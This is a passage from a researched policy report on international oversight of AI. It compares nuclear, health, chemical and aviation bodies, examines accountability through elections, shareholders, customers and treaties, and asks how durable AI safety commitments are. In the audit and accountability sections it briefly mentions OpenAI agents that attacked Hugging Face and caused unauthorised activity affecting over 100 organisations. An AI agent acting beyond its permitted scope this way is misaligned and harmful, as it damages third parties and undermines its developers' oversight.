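The IAEA's statute obliges the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but after finding Iran non-compliant, the board put off the report for 15 months to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to report Iran on September 9, 2026, by 23 to 3, with Russia and China among those against. Eight members abstained, and another could not vote because it was behind with its dues, according to Hindustan Times' *UN nuclear watchdog board 'reports' Iran to the UN Security Council*. Russia and China can veto new sanctions. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear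 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility".

A veto in the Security Council does not always protect a state. When the Council lifted sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed that they would return if a party to the deal complained, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to end the relief, but not to prolong it. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, although Russia and China denied that the step was valid.

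Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, called the September resolution a "political tool" and said Iran would cooperate only as far as "circumstances and safety permit". Two of the states demanding disclosure and access for inspectors had bombed the sites or supported the bombing, and Iran may fear that revealing where its uranium is would help them bomb it too. None of this proves that Iran has diverted material to a weapon, but the agency can no longer tell whether it has.

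### Smallpox and the stocks that remained

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union proposed in 1958 that the WHO eradicate it, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967. Both superpowers donated vaccine. Health workers looked for cases and vaccinated the people around each one. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

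The WHO was trying to eradicate malaria in the same period, with much the same backing, including American support, but gave up in 1969. Smallpox, which it did eradicate, was an easier target. It spread only between people and left a visible rash, and one cheap vaccination gave years of protection. Mosquitoes carried malaria and became resistant to insecticide.

In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had apparently escaped from a laboratory in her building. The WHO had been persuading laboratories to destroy their samples of the virus or send them to a few secure centres, and by 1984 only two declared stocks remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. WHO teams still inspect both. In this working example of shared stewardship, states hold the virus and an international body checks how they keep it. But the arrangement covers only known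 stocks. In 2014 staff at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom.

### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

A new lung disease, SARS, appeared in southern China in November 2002, and the Chinese authorities at first said little about it. In March 2003 the WHO issued a global alert, and in April it advised travellers to put off trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong. No treaty clearly authorised it to do this. Its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, also criticised China publicly. The outbreak was over by July, with 774 deaths. Barnett and Finnemore's account explains how she could do so much. Airlines and travellers followed the WHO because they believed its experts. The WHO was also lucky that most SARS patients infected others only after they were visibly ill.

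The WHO was much slower over Ebola in West Africa. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014, and the aid group Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June that it was out of control, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until August 8. More than 11,000 people died in the outbreak. In internal emails obtained by the Associated Press, officials worried in June that a declaration would anger the affected countries.

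Both possible explanations for failure apply here. Member states had approved a budget that cut the WHO's money for outbreaks and crises by about half. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking found in 2015 that the organisation also lacked the culture for emergency work. The worries about offending governments came from the WHO's own staff. Governments in each region vote on who becomes its regional director, which gives the directors a reason to avoid embarrassing those governments.

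The WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on January 30, 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reported in May 2021 that the WHO could have done so by January 22. The panel criticized governments more harshly, because most of them waited through February, which it called a lost month, despite the WHO's declaration. It recommended that the WHO have the right to investigate outbreaks at short notice and to publish its findings without asking the government concerned.

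Member states have not given it that right. They amended the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, and the changes took effect in most of them on September 19, 2025. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but give the WHO no new powers, according to the South Centre (2025). In *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, Burci (2026) points out that the United States had started the process. It later rejected the amendments.

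The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty, has moved more slowly. The WHO's members adopted it in May 2025 without the United States. PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) explains that countries can't sign it until they settle an annex on how they share samples of dangerous pathogens and what vaccines and treatments they receive in return, and that it then needs 60 ratifications. Richer and poorer countries remain far apart on the annex, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. They missed the May 2026 deadline for settling it. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that a ninth round of talks ended on November 13, with three more planned before a new deadline in May 2027.

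### Chemical weapons, biological weapons and airliners

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million a year. Its inspectors checked the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which ended in July 2023 when the United States destroyed its last shells and rockets. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that state has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

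Syria joined the OPCW in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons, including sarin in 2017. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto there, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. But a majority can also remove an independent official. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to dismiss the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, and won the vote. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

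The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and a support office of about four people. The Soviet Union violated it for years. Governments spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. The first objection has some force, because a biological programme can start from a flask and use the same equipment as a vaccine factory, whereas armies store chemical weapons by the tonne. American chemical manufacturers had supported inspections under the chemical treaty, but drug companies were wary of inspections under the biological one.

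Civil aviation relies less on coercion. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), founded under a 1944 treaty, sets standards for aircraft, crews and airports and audits how well governments enforce them. It cannot fine an airline or ground a plane, but its members can keep out airlines from countries with poor oversight, and both the United States and the European Union restrict such airlines. If a government ignores the standards, its airlines can therefore lose valuable routes.

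Passengers were roughly 40 times less likely to die on a flight in 2018–22 than in 1968–77. Manufacturers, airlines and national regulators all contributed to this improvement, but an arrangement that relies on national regulators is also vulnerable to their mistakes. For example, authorities abroad had largely accepted the flawed American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### What success depended on, and whether AI has it

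The successful bodies usually had something they could measure or see. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count chemical shells, and health workers could see a smallpox rash. For AI, advanced chips are the best thing to track, because few companies make them and large data centres are hard to hide. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest that controlling such inputs could make monitoring easier. They also cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years and $1 million in six. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres might catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss later ones trained in smaller centres.

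AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA's 25 kg. Inspectors cannot tell what a model can do by counting chips, and tests of the model can be wrong. They could still check narrower facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised or how many copies of the weights are on its servers.

International bodies have also been limited by what states let them see. Iraq's secret programme survived regular inspections because inspectors saw only what Iraq declared, and the WHO had to ask China's permission to investigate the origins of COVID-19. No international body has a right to enter an AI laboratory. Developers would worry about trade secrets, as chemical companies did, but the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a site cover sensitive equipment while inspectors check for banned activity. Some AI companies have promised to give outside evaluators access. A treaty could build on that, although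 a company can usually end a visit it has agreed to voluntarily.

International bodies need the great powers to consent to their work, or at least not obstruct it. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox and to write the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the treaty exempts five states, including those two, from the safeguards it imposes on its other members. The IAEA has therefore mainly inspected countries that the strongest powers wanted to restrain. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the strongest powers themselves, since American and Chinese institutions produce most of the notable models.

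The OPCW is a more encouraging precedent, because its inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their stocks. But both countries had already decided that they could do without chemical weapons. Neither the United States nor China thinks that about AI, and the United States voted against even a UN panel with no right to inspect anything. Ho and colleagues expect monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, but think the great powers could have a shared interest in safety. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, adds that proposals based on bodies founded decades ago may underestimate how far states have since moved away from creating new ones. Still, not every state has to consent at the start. ICAO's standards had been in use for more than 20 years when the Soviet Union joined in 1970.

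Aviation also had the advantage that countries followed its standards to get access to air routes. Many countries likewise accepted nuclear safeguards partly in return for civilian nuclear technology. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to frontier AI could be the reward for joining an AI regime, but that access could spread the capability the regime was meant to contain. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

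AI has an advantage over reactors here if the supplier keeps the weights. A country that uses a model over the internet can lose access the day it breaks the rules, while Canada could not take its reactor back. But governments may hesitate to depend on a model that somebody else can switch off.

On present evidence, AI partly meets the first condition and could offer the benefit. It lacks a right of access and the consent of the United States, and that consent would probably have to come before the right of access.

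### Weak compared with what?

Critics call these bodies toothless, and the arithmetic of deterrence supports the criticism. Inspectors can't make up for governments that are unwilling to act. Suppose that a state would gain 10 units by cheating on a treaty and lose 50 if punished, and that inspectors catch 80% of cheats. If other states always punish detected cheats, the expected penalty is 40, which is more than the gain. If they punish only one detected cheat in ten, the expected penalty falls to 4, and even perfect inspectors would raise it only to 5.

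Defenders reply that the IAEA should be compared with a world without it. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. American alliances and pressure, the cost of a bomb and many countries' own reluctance all contributed, so the IAEA deserves only part of the credit. But a country that gives up the bomb needs some assurance that its neighbours have done the same. Without inspectors, it would have to rely on their word and its own intelligence agencies, which can be wrong, as such agencies were about Iraq in 2003.

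The case of Iran supports both sides of the argument. The IAEA did not prevent the build-up of highly enriched uranium or the war. But governments know about the 440.9 kg stockpile because inspectors measured it as it grew, and since the inspectors lost access, nobody outside Iran has been able to confirm where all of it is.

Having an international body is not always better than having none. Before 1991, regular inspections of Iraq found nothing wrong, which gave other governments a reason to worry less about it. Without inspectors, those governments might have been more suspicious. An AI inspectorate could do similar harm if it certified a laboratory after seeing only the models the laboratory chose to declare. The IAEA now makes a distinction that would reduce this danger. It can conclude that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol,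 but for most others it vouches only for the material they have declared.

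## How do elections, shareholders, customers and treaties hold an AI steward to account?

An inspector can report a fault, but somebody else has to decide whether it broke a rule and penalise the offender. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), divide accountability into standards, information and penalties. OpenAI gave more than 100 organisations information when it told them about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. But those organisations had never had a say in the standards for OpenAI's tests, and most had no easy way to penalise the company.

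Grant and Keohane also ask who is entitled to hold a steward to account. Under their delegation model, the people who entrusted the steward with power have that right, such as a government's voters or a company's shareholders, while under their participation model, the people affected by its decisions do. The hospital in Nairobi that depended on Anthropic's choice of first users would be entitled to hold the company to account only under the participation model.

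### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Exit can weaken voice, as Hirschman saw in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and losing their fares put little pressure on the railway because the state covered its losses.

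Shareholders can sell their shares or vote, customers can switch products or complain, and states can withdraw from a treaty or argue for changing it. But nobody can opt out of the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic, which threatens people whether or not they use the product. They need a say in how AI is controlled, and elections, shareholder votes, customer pressure and treaties distribute that say very unevenly.

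| | Elections | Shareholders | Customers | Treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Citizens with a vote | Owners of voting shares | Buyers of the product | Member states |
| What they can know | What journalists, opponents and hearings uncover | Company filings and the share price | How well the product works for them | What states report and let inspectors see |
| How fast it acts | Years | Seconds to sell, months to replace directors | Days for an app, years for a hospital system | Months to years |
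| Before or after harm | Mostly after | Either, if directors can stop a release | Mostly after, though big buyers can set conditions | Inspection before, penalties after |
| Whom it leaves out | Foreigners, children and future generations | Everyone without voting shares | Everyone who never bought the product | States outside the treaty, and people whose governments ignore them |

### What voters reward

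Voters who have little reason to study AI policy can still hold a government to account by voting retrospectively, which means judging it by how things went under it. This works badly for disasters that a government prevents. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

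Voters may also punish politicians for things outside their control. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that New Jersey's beach towns turned against President Woodrow Wilson in 1916 because of shark attacks that summer. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall looked at many more shark attacks and elections and found little sign of such an effect. The finding about preparedness is more worrying for AI, since a government that spends money guarding model weights will have nothing to show voters if it succeeds.

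### AI in the elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress on November 3, 2026. In exit polling reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their decision. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* how Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio defeated Republicans after campaigning on unease about data centres. According to NDTV Profit, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, and the new members of the House include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado.

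The poll does not show that AI decided the result, because people can call an issue a major factor and still vote as they would have anyway. The president's party usually loses midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. AI probably helped the Democrats, but nobody can yet say by how much. Much of the anger about AI was over data centres and electricity bills, which people can see for themselves. Politicians learn very little from a vote against a local data centre about how to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

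Politicians may still act on what they think voters meant. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) reported that the side crypto and AI groups supported had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with results by the next morning. A former White House adviser told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

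### What the new Congress can do

When the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, it can start by demanding information from AI companies. In October, House Democrats asked five AI developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The companies were free to refuse. From January, the same members will control committees that can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Greg Casar, who leads the party's progressives in the House, wants AI executives to testify under oath.

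Congress can also investigate the government's own conduct as a steward. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) report in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has promised to investigate both the chip designer Nvidia and the Commerce Department. The department restricted Anthropic's models in June.

Setting standards and penalties will be harder. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would let people sue a developer when its AI causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats also disagree about whether developers should need licences.

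AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) quotes Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, who thinks an AI law is much more likely than people expect. Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. A crisis could also build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, but a law passed that way would come too late to protect the crisis's victims.

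### OpenAI's board and its foundation

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who can dismiss its chief executive. At OpenAI, the board of a non-profit controlled the business, and investors did not elect that board. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave few details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom stood to make money from a planned share sale, threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

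The directors had the legal power to punish Altman, the chief executive, but the employees' threat to quit was stronger. The directors were not necessarily right to remove him. A law firm that later reviewed the events found that they had acted within their authority, but that his conduct had not required his removal.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and Microsoft held roughly 27% of the shares, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission, not profit, in safety decisions.

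These powers are substantial on paper, but when the new structure began, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would largely have been checking their own decisions. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a stock market listing but had not decided when to go ahead.

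### Who controls Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares that carry votes but no claim on profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove most of the directors. The other gives the seven founders together 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

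Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9% of the votes. The company warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders decide by majority how to cast their votes, so no single founder controls the company. The founders' voting share expires some time after fewer than three of them remain in the group that holds it.

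Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. In October the trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look suited to good corporate governance but not to AI safety. On his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board has a safety and risk committee, but its two members in October came from a drug company and the first Trump White House.

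Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but controls roughly three-fifths of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals for equal voting rights, and he has voted them down. Elon Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. SpaceX raised a record $86 billion when it went public in June, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*, and Musk kept most of the votes. Investors who dislike how he runs the AI business can sell their shares, but they would also give up their stake in the rocket and satellite businesses.

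### What stock listings changed

Anthropic's stock market listing gave outsiders more information about the company but little power over it. It had to describe its risks in a document that anyone in the world can read without owning a share. The company warned that damages from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

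*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales, and that its suppliers Google and Broadcom were among the buyers. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion before the sale and has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, so it will need much more money from customers, lenders or investors. The founders cannot lose a vote, but they still have to keep these groups willing to provide it.

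### Why shareholders may punish caution

Suppose a six-month delay would cost a developer's shareholders $20 billion and lower the chance of the hypothetical $10 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point. The delay would reduce the world's expected losses from the catastrophe by $50 billion. But the firm would bear only $1 trillion of those losses, so its shareholders would save $5 billion on average and end up $15 billion worse off. Directors who answered only to shareholders would refuse to delay. If they delayed anyway, the share price might fall until somebody could buy enough shares to replace the directors.

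Investors who own a little of every listed company have more reason to be careful. If the catastrophe would also destroy $4 trillion of value in other companies, the same delay would be worth $25 billion to them, more than the $20 billion it would cost. They would also recover part of that cost through the higher profits of rival developers. Large pension and index funds are close to this position, but they have little voting power at Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX, and many fund managers are paid to beat the market this year.

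Technology shares fell sharply two days after the November 2026 election, partly because investors feared that Congress would slow AI development and partly because they doubted that spending on AI would pay off.

Founders who cannot be outvoted can ignore such pressure, which is the best argument for Anthropic's structure, but they can also ignore investors who want more caution. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that went public with unequal voting rights outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years. Investors may therefore be content with weak control as long as the company makes money.

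Shareholders can also sue. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders accused its directors of failing to oversee safety, and in 2021 the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case. The money went to Boeing, not to the victims' families.

### When customers can discipline a firm

Customers can act with much less organisation than voters or shareholders. When OpenAI took over Pentagon work after the government's break with Anthropic in February 2026, many people deleted ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Within days OpenAI announced tighter wording against domestic surveillance. Switching worked because the decision was public, there was a good alternative, and changing apps took a few minutes.

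A hospital that has built a model into its records system can't leave so easily, but it may have more influence over the company that supplies it. Anthropic told investors that it depends on a limited number of customers. A few large ones could refuse to renew their contracts unless an independent auditor had checked how the company guards its weights. They would have to care enough about security to ask for this, and customers usually notice performance first. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to models that people disliked and to a strong rival from OpenAI.

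Even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay for other people's safety. Suppose a cheaper model saves each of 100 million customers $20 a year but raises the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected harm is $10 billion, or $1.25 for each of the world's 8 billion people. Every customer is better off buying the cheaper model, and together they save $2 billion. People who aren't customers bear nearly all of the expected harm, but they can't put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription.

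### Why states keep their treaties

Treaties could give some influence to some people who are neither the steward's customers nor voters in its country, because their governments can negotiate for them. A treaty on AI might require states to report large training runs, admit inspectors and accept sanctions for violations. Since private firms do most of the training, each state would also need laws to make its firms comply.

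States obey most of their treaties most of the time. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s that violations usually come from unclear rules or a lack of means to comply, so help and discussion do more good than sanctions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply because the treaties require so little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger penalties.

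Suppose ten countries sign a treaty to report training runs that their companies already announce. All ten would comply, and nothing would change. If a second treaty required a six-month safety review that none of them would otherwise carry out, and only six complied, its compliance rate would be 60%, but six countries would have become more careful.

The White House Accord, though not a treaty, needs the same test. Even if all six companies meet its deadlines, we will still have to ask which of them did anything they had not already planned.

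Shallow agreements can deepen. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required countries to halve their use of certain chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and later amendments phased the chemicals out. This supports the hope that a modest AI treaty could become stricter over time. But the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and industry was finding substitutes, so Downs and his colleagues could also cite it in support of their view.

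### Penalties after a catastrophe

The threat of punishment can deter a firm only if someone can still impose it after the harm. Suppose a developer would gain $5 billion by skipping a safety test, but doing so would raise the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the firm would still be worth $1 trillion after a catastrophe and courts were certain to take all of it, the expected penalty would be $10 billion, and the firm would run the test. But if there were only a 20% chance that anyone could identify and punish the firm after a catastrophe, the expected penalty would fall to $2 billion, and skipping the test would be profitable. A larger fine would not change this, because the courts could not take more than the firm is worth.

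A penalty for skipping the test avoids this problem. If inspectors had a 50% chance of noticing and the fine were $12 billion, the expected penalty would be $6 billion whether or not a catastrophe followed. It would also give an executive who was sure the model was safe a reason to run the test.

Voters can replace a government after a recession and see whether the next one does better, but an irreversible catastrophe leaves no chance to learn from the mistake. Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability, which works mainly by judging what power-holders have done, from checks that prevent them from acting. People need both for the worst AI risks.

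### Approval, audits and whistleblowers

Under prior approval, a developer must convince a separate body that a system is safe enough before using it, so the public does not have to prove harm afterwards. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so approval at release would have come too late to stop them. An effective rule would therefore also have to cover training and internal use. Prior approval would delay systems, including those that turn out to be harmless, and the approving body would itself need oversight.

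Independent audits would give that body facts the developer might not volunteer. Auditors who could examine logs and talk to staff might discover that a company had skipped a test, but they could not stop the release without the authority to do so. Without audits, officials deciding whether to approve a release would have to rely on the developer's own account.

Employees often learn of a danger before any auditor does. In 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between signing a promise not to criticise the company and risking the loss of shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Soon afterwards, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried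 them were not yet illegal.

California's 2025 AI law, which Scott Wiener wrote, partly fills that gap. It protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to do so. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might have to rely on the older laws.

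## Do AI commitments survive a change of leadership?

Prior approval, audits and whistleblower protections help only while the rules that require them remain in force. A new government can repeal a rule, and a company can rewrite its policy. Promises are clearly at risk when leaders change, but the leader who made a promise may also stop wanting to keep it.

### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a government whose goals never change can have good reason to abandon its best plan. Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will not pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build on the flood plain anyway and the government then builds the dams.

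The plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that it is best when the government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out. People decide what to do today partly by what they expect policy to be tomorrow. By tomorrow those decisions have been made, so a policymaker who does whatever is best from then on has no reason to take them into account. The work helped win the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

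An AI company can face the same problem. Suppose a developer promises to pause training if its safeguards fall behind, and the trust this earns from recruits and customers is worth $10 billion to it. Three years later the safeguards do fall behind, and a pause would cost $6 billion. Making the promise and keeping it would leave the firm $4 billion better off, so it could have promised sincerely. But by then it already has the $10 billion, and pausing would only lose it money. If recruits and customers had foreseen this, they would not have believed the promise, and the firm would have gained nothing. The firm would therefore have benefited from a way to make its promise binding.

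### How institutions bind a successor

Rulers who borrow money have the same difficulty. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe two ways a ruler can convince lenders that he will repay. He can build a record of keeping his word, or accept rules that leave him no room to break it.

A good record protects lenders only while the ruler cares enough about the future. Let V be what it will be worth to be believed later, δ the weight he gives to the future (between 0 and 1) and C the cost of keeping the promise now. He keeps it if:

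δV > C

If a ruler can gain 6 now by breaking his word or 8 later by keeping it, his choice depends on how much he values the future. If he values later gains at 90% of immediate ones, keeping his word is worth 7.2 to him, so he keeps it. If war threatens his throne and he values later gains at only 50%, keeping his word is worth 4, so he breaks it. North and Weingast note that rulers often defaulted under the strain of major wars. A company that expects a rival to overtake it within months may likewise care little about its reputation in five years.

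England's Stuart kings had a poor record of repaying loans on time. In 1604–05 the Crown forced its subjects to lend it £111,891 for a year, and at the end of 1609 it still owed £20,363. After the revolution of 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and its borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years. Some historians doubt that the new constitution explains so much, since interest rates did not fall at once. The argument also depends on Parliament's members having represented people with wealth to lend, because a Parliament of debtors might have voted to default.

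In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist Tsebelis (1995) gave the name "veto player" to anyone whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. Presidents, legislative chambers and coalition parties can all be veto players. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players rises or as they disagree more.

### Biden's AI order and the two safety institutes

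On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when Biden left office. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A president can revoke an executive order without anyone else's agreement.

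To repeal a statute, Trump would have needed both houses of Congress, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. His party held both houses in 2025, which made the veto players more likely to agree. Even so, repeal is hard. Republicans also held the presidency and both houses in 2017, and had promised for seven years to repeal Barack Obama's healthcare law, but their bill failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51.

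A president can decline to enforce a law that is still in place. In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. On his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that instruction several times while he sought a deal.

The American and British AI safety institutes outlasted Biden's order, though under new names. In February 2025, seven months after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. It gave up work on bias and freedom of speech and added a team on criminal misuse. In June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to make voluntary testing agreements with companies, examine foreign AI systems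 and oppose foreign regulation he considered burdensome.

Neither institute was created by statute, so ministers could change their remits without a vote. But both kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The new governments also wanted to know about those dangers, and a commitment is more likely to survive when new leaders have their own reasons to keep it.

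### OpenAI's computing power and Google's weapons pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Citing people familiar with the matter, Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never given it the promised share. The pledge had no yearly schedule and nobody outside could check it, so OpenAI could miss it without revoking it.

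Google published its AI principles in June 2018, days after it decided to leave Project Maven. It promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed both promises. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead in developing it, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

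### Anthropic's pause condition

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It required the company to have matching safeguards if its models reached a given level of dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The condition did not depend on what other companies did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI interprets the commitment as a promise to pause.

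In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this condition. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company will delay a highly capable model to make it safe if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. "Highly capable" means, for now, that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

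These promises do not cover a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic no longer promises to stop in that situation, which is when developers have the most reason to cut back on safety, according to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests were ambiguous, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. The US government had moved towards promoting AI and away from regulating it. The company also thought no firm could meet the strictest security standards alone.

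Competition was the other main reason. According to the policy, if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

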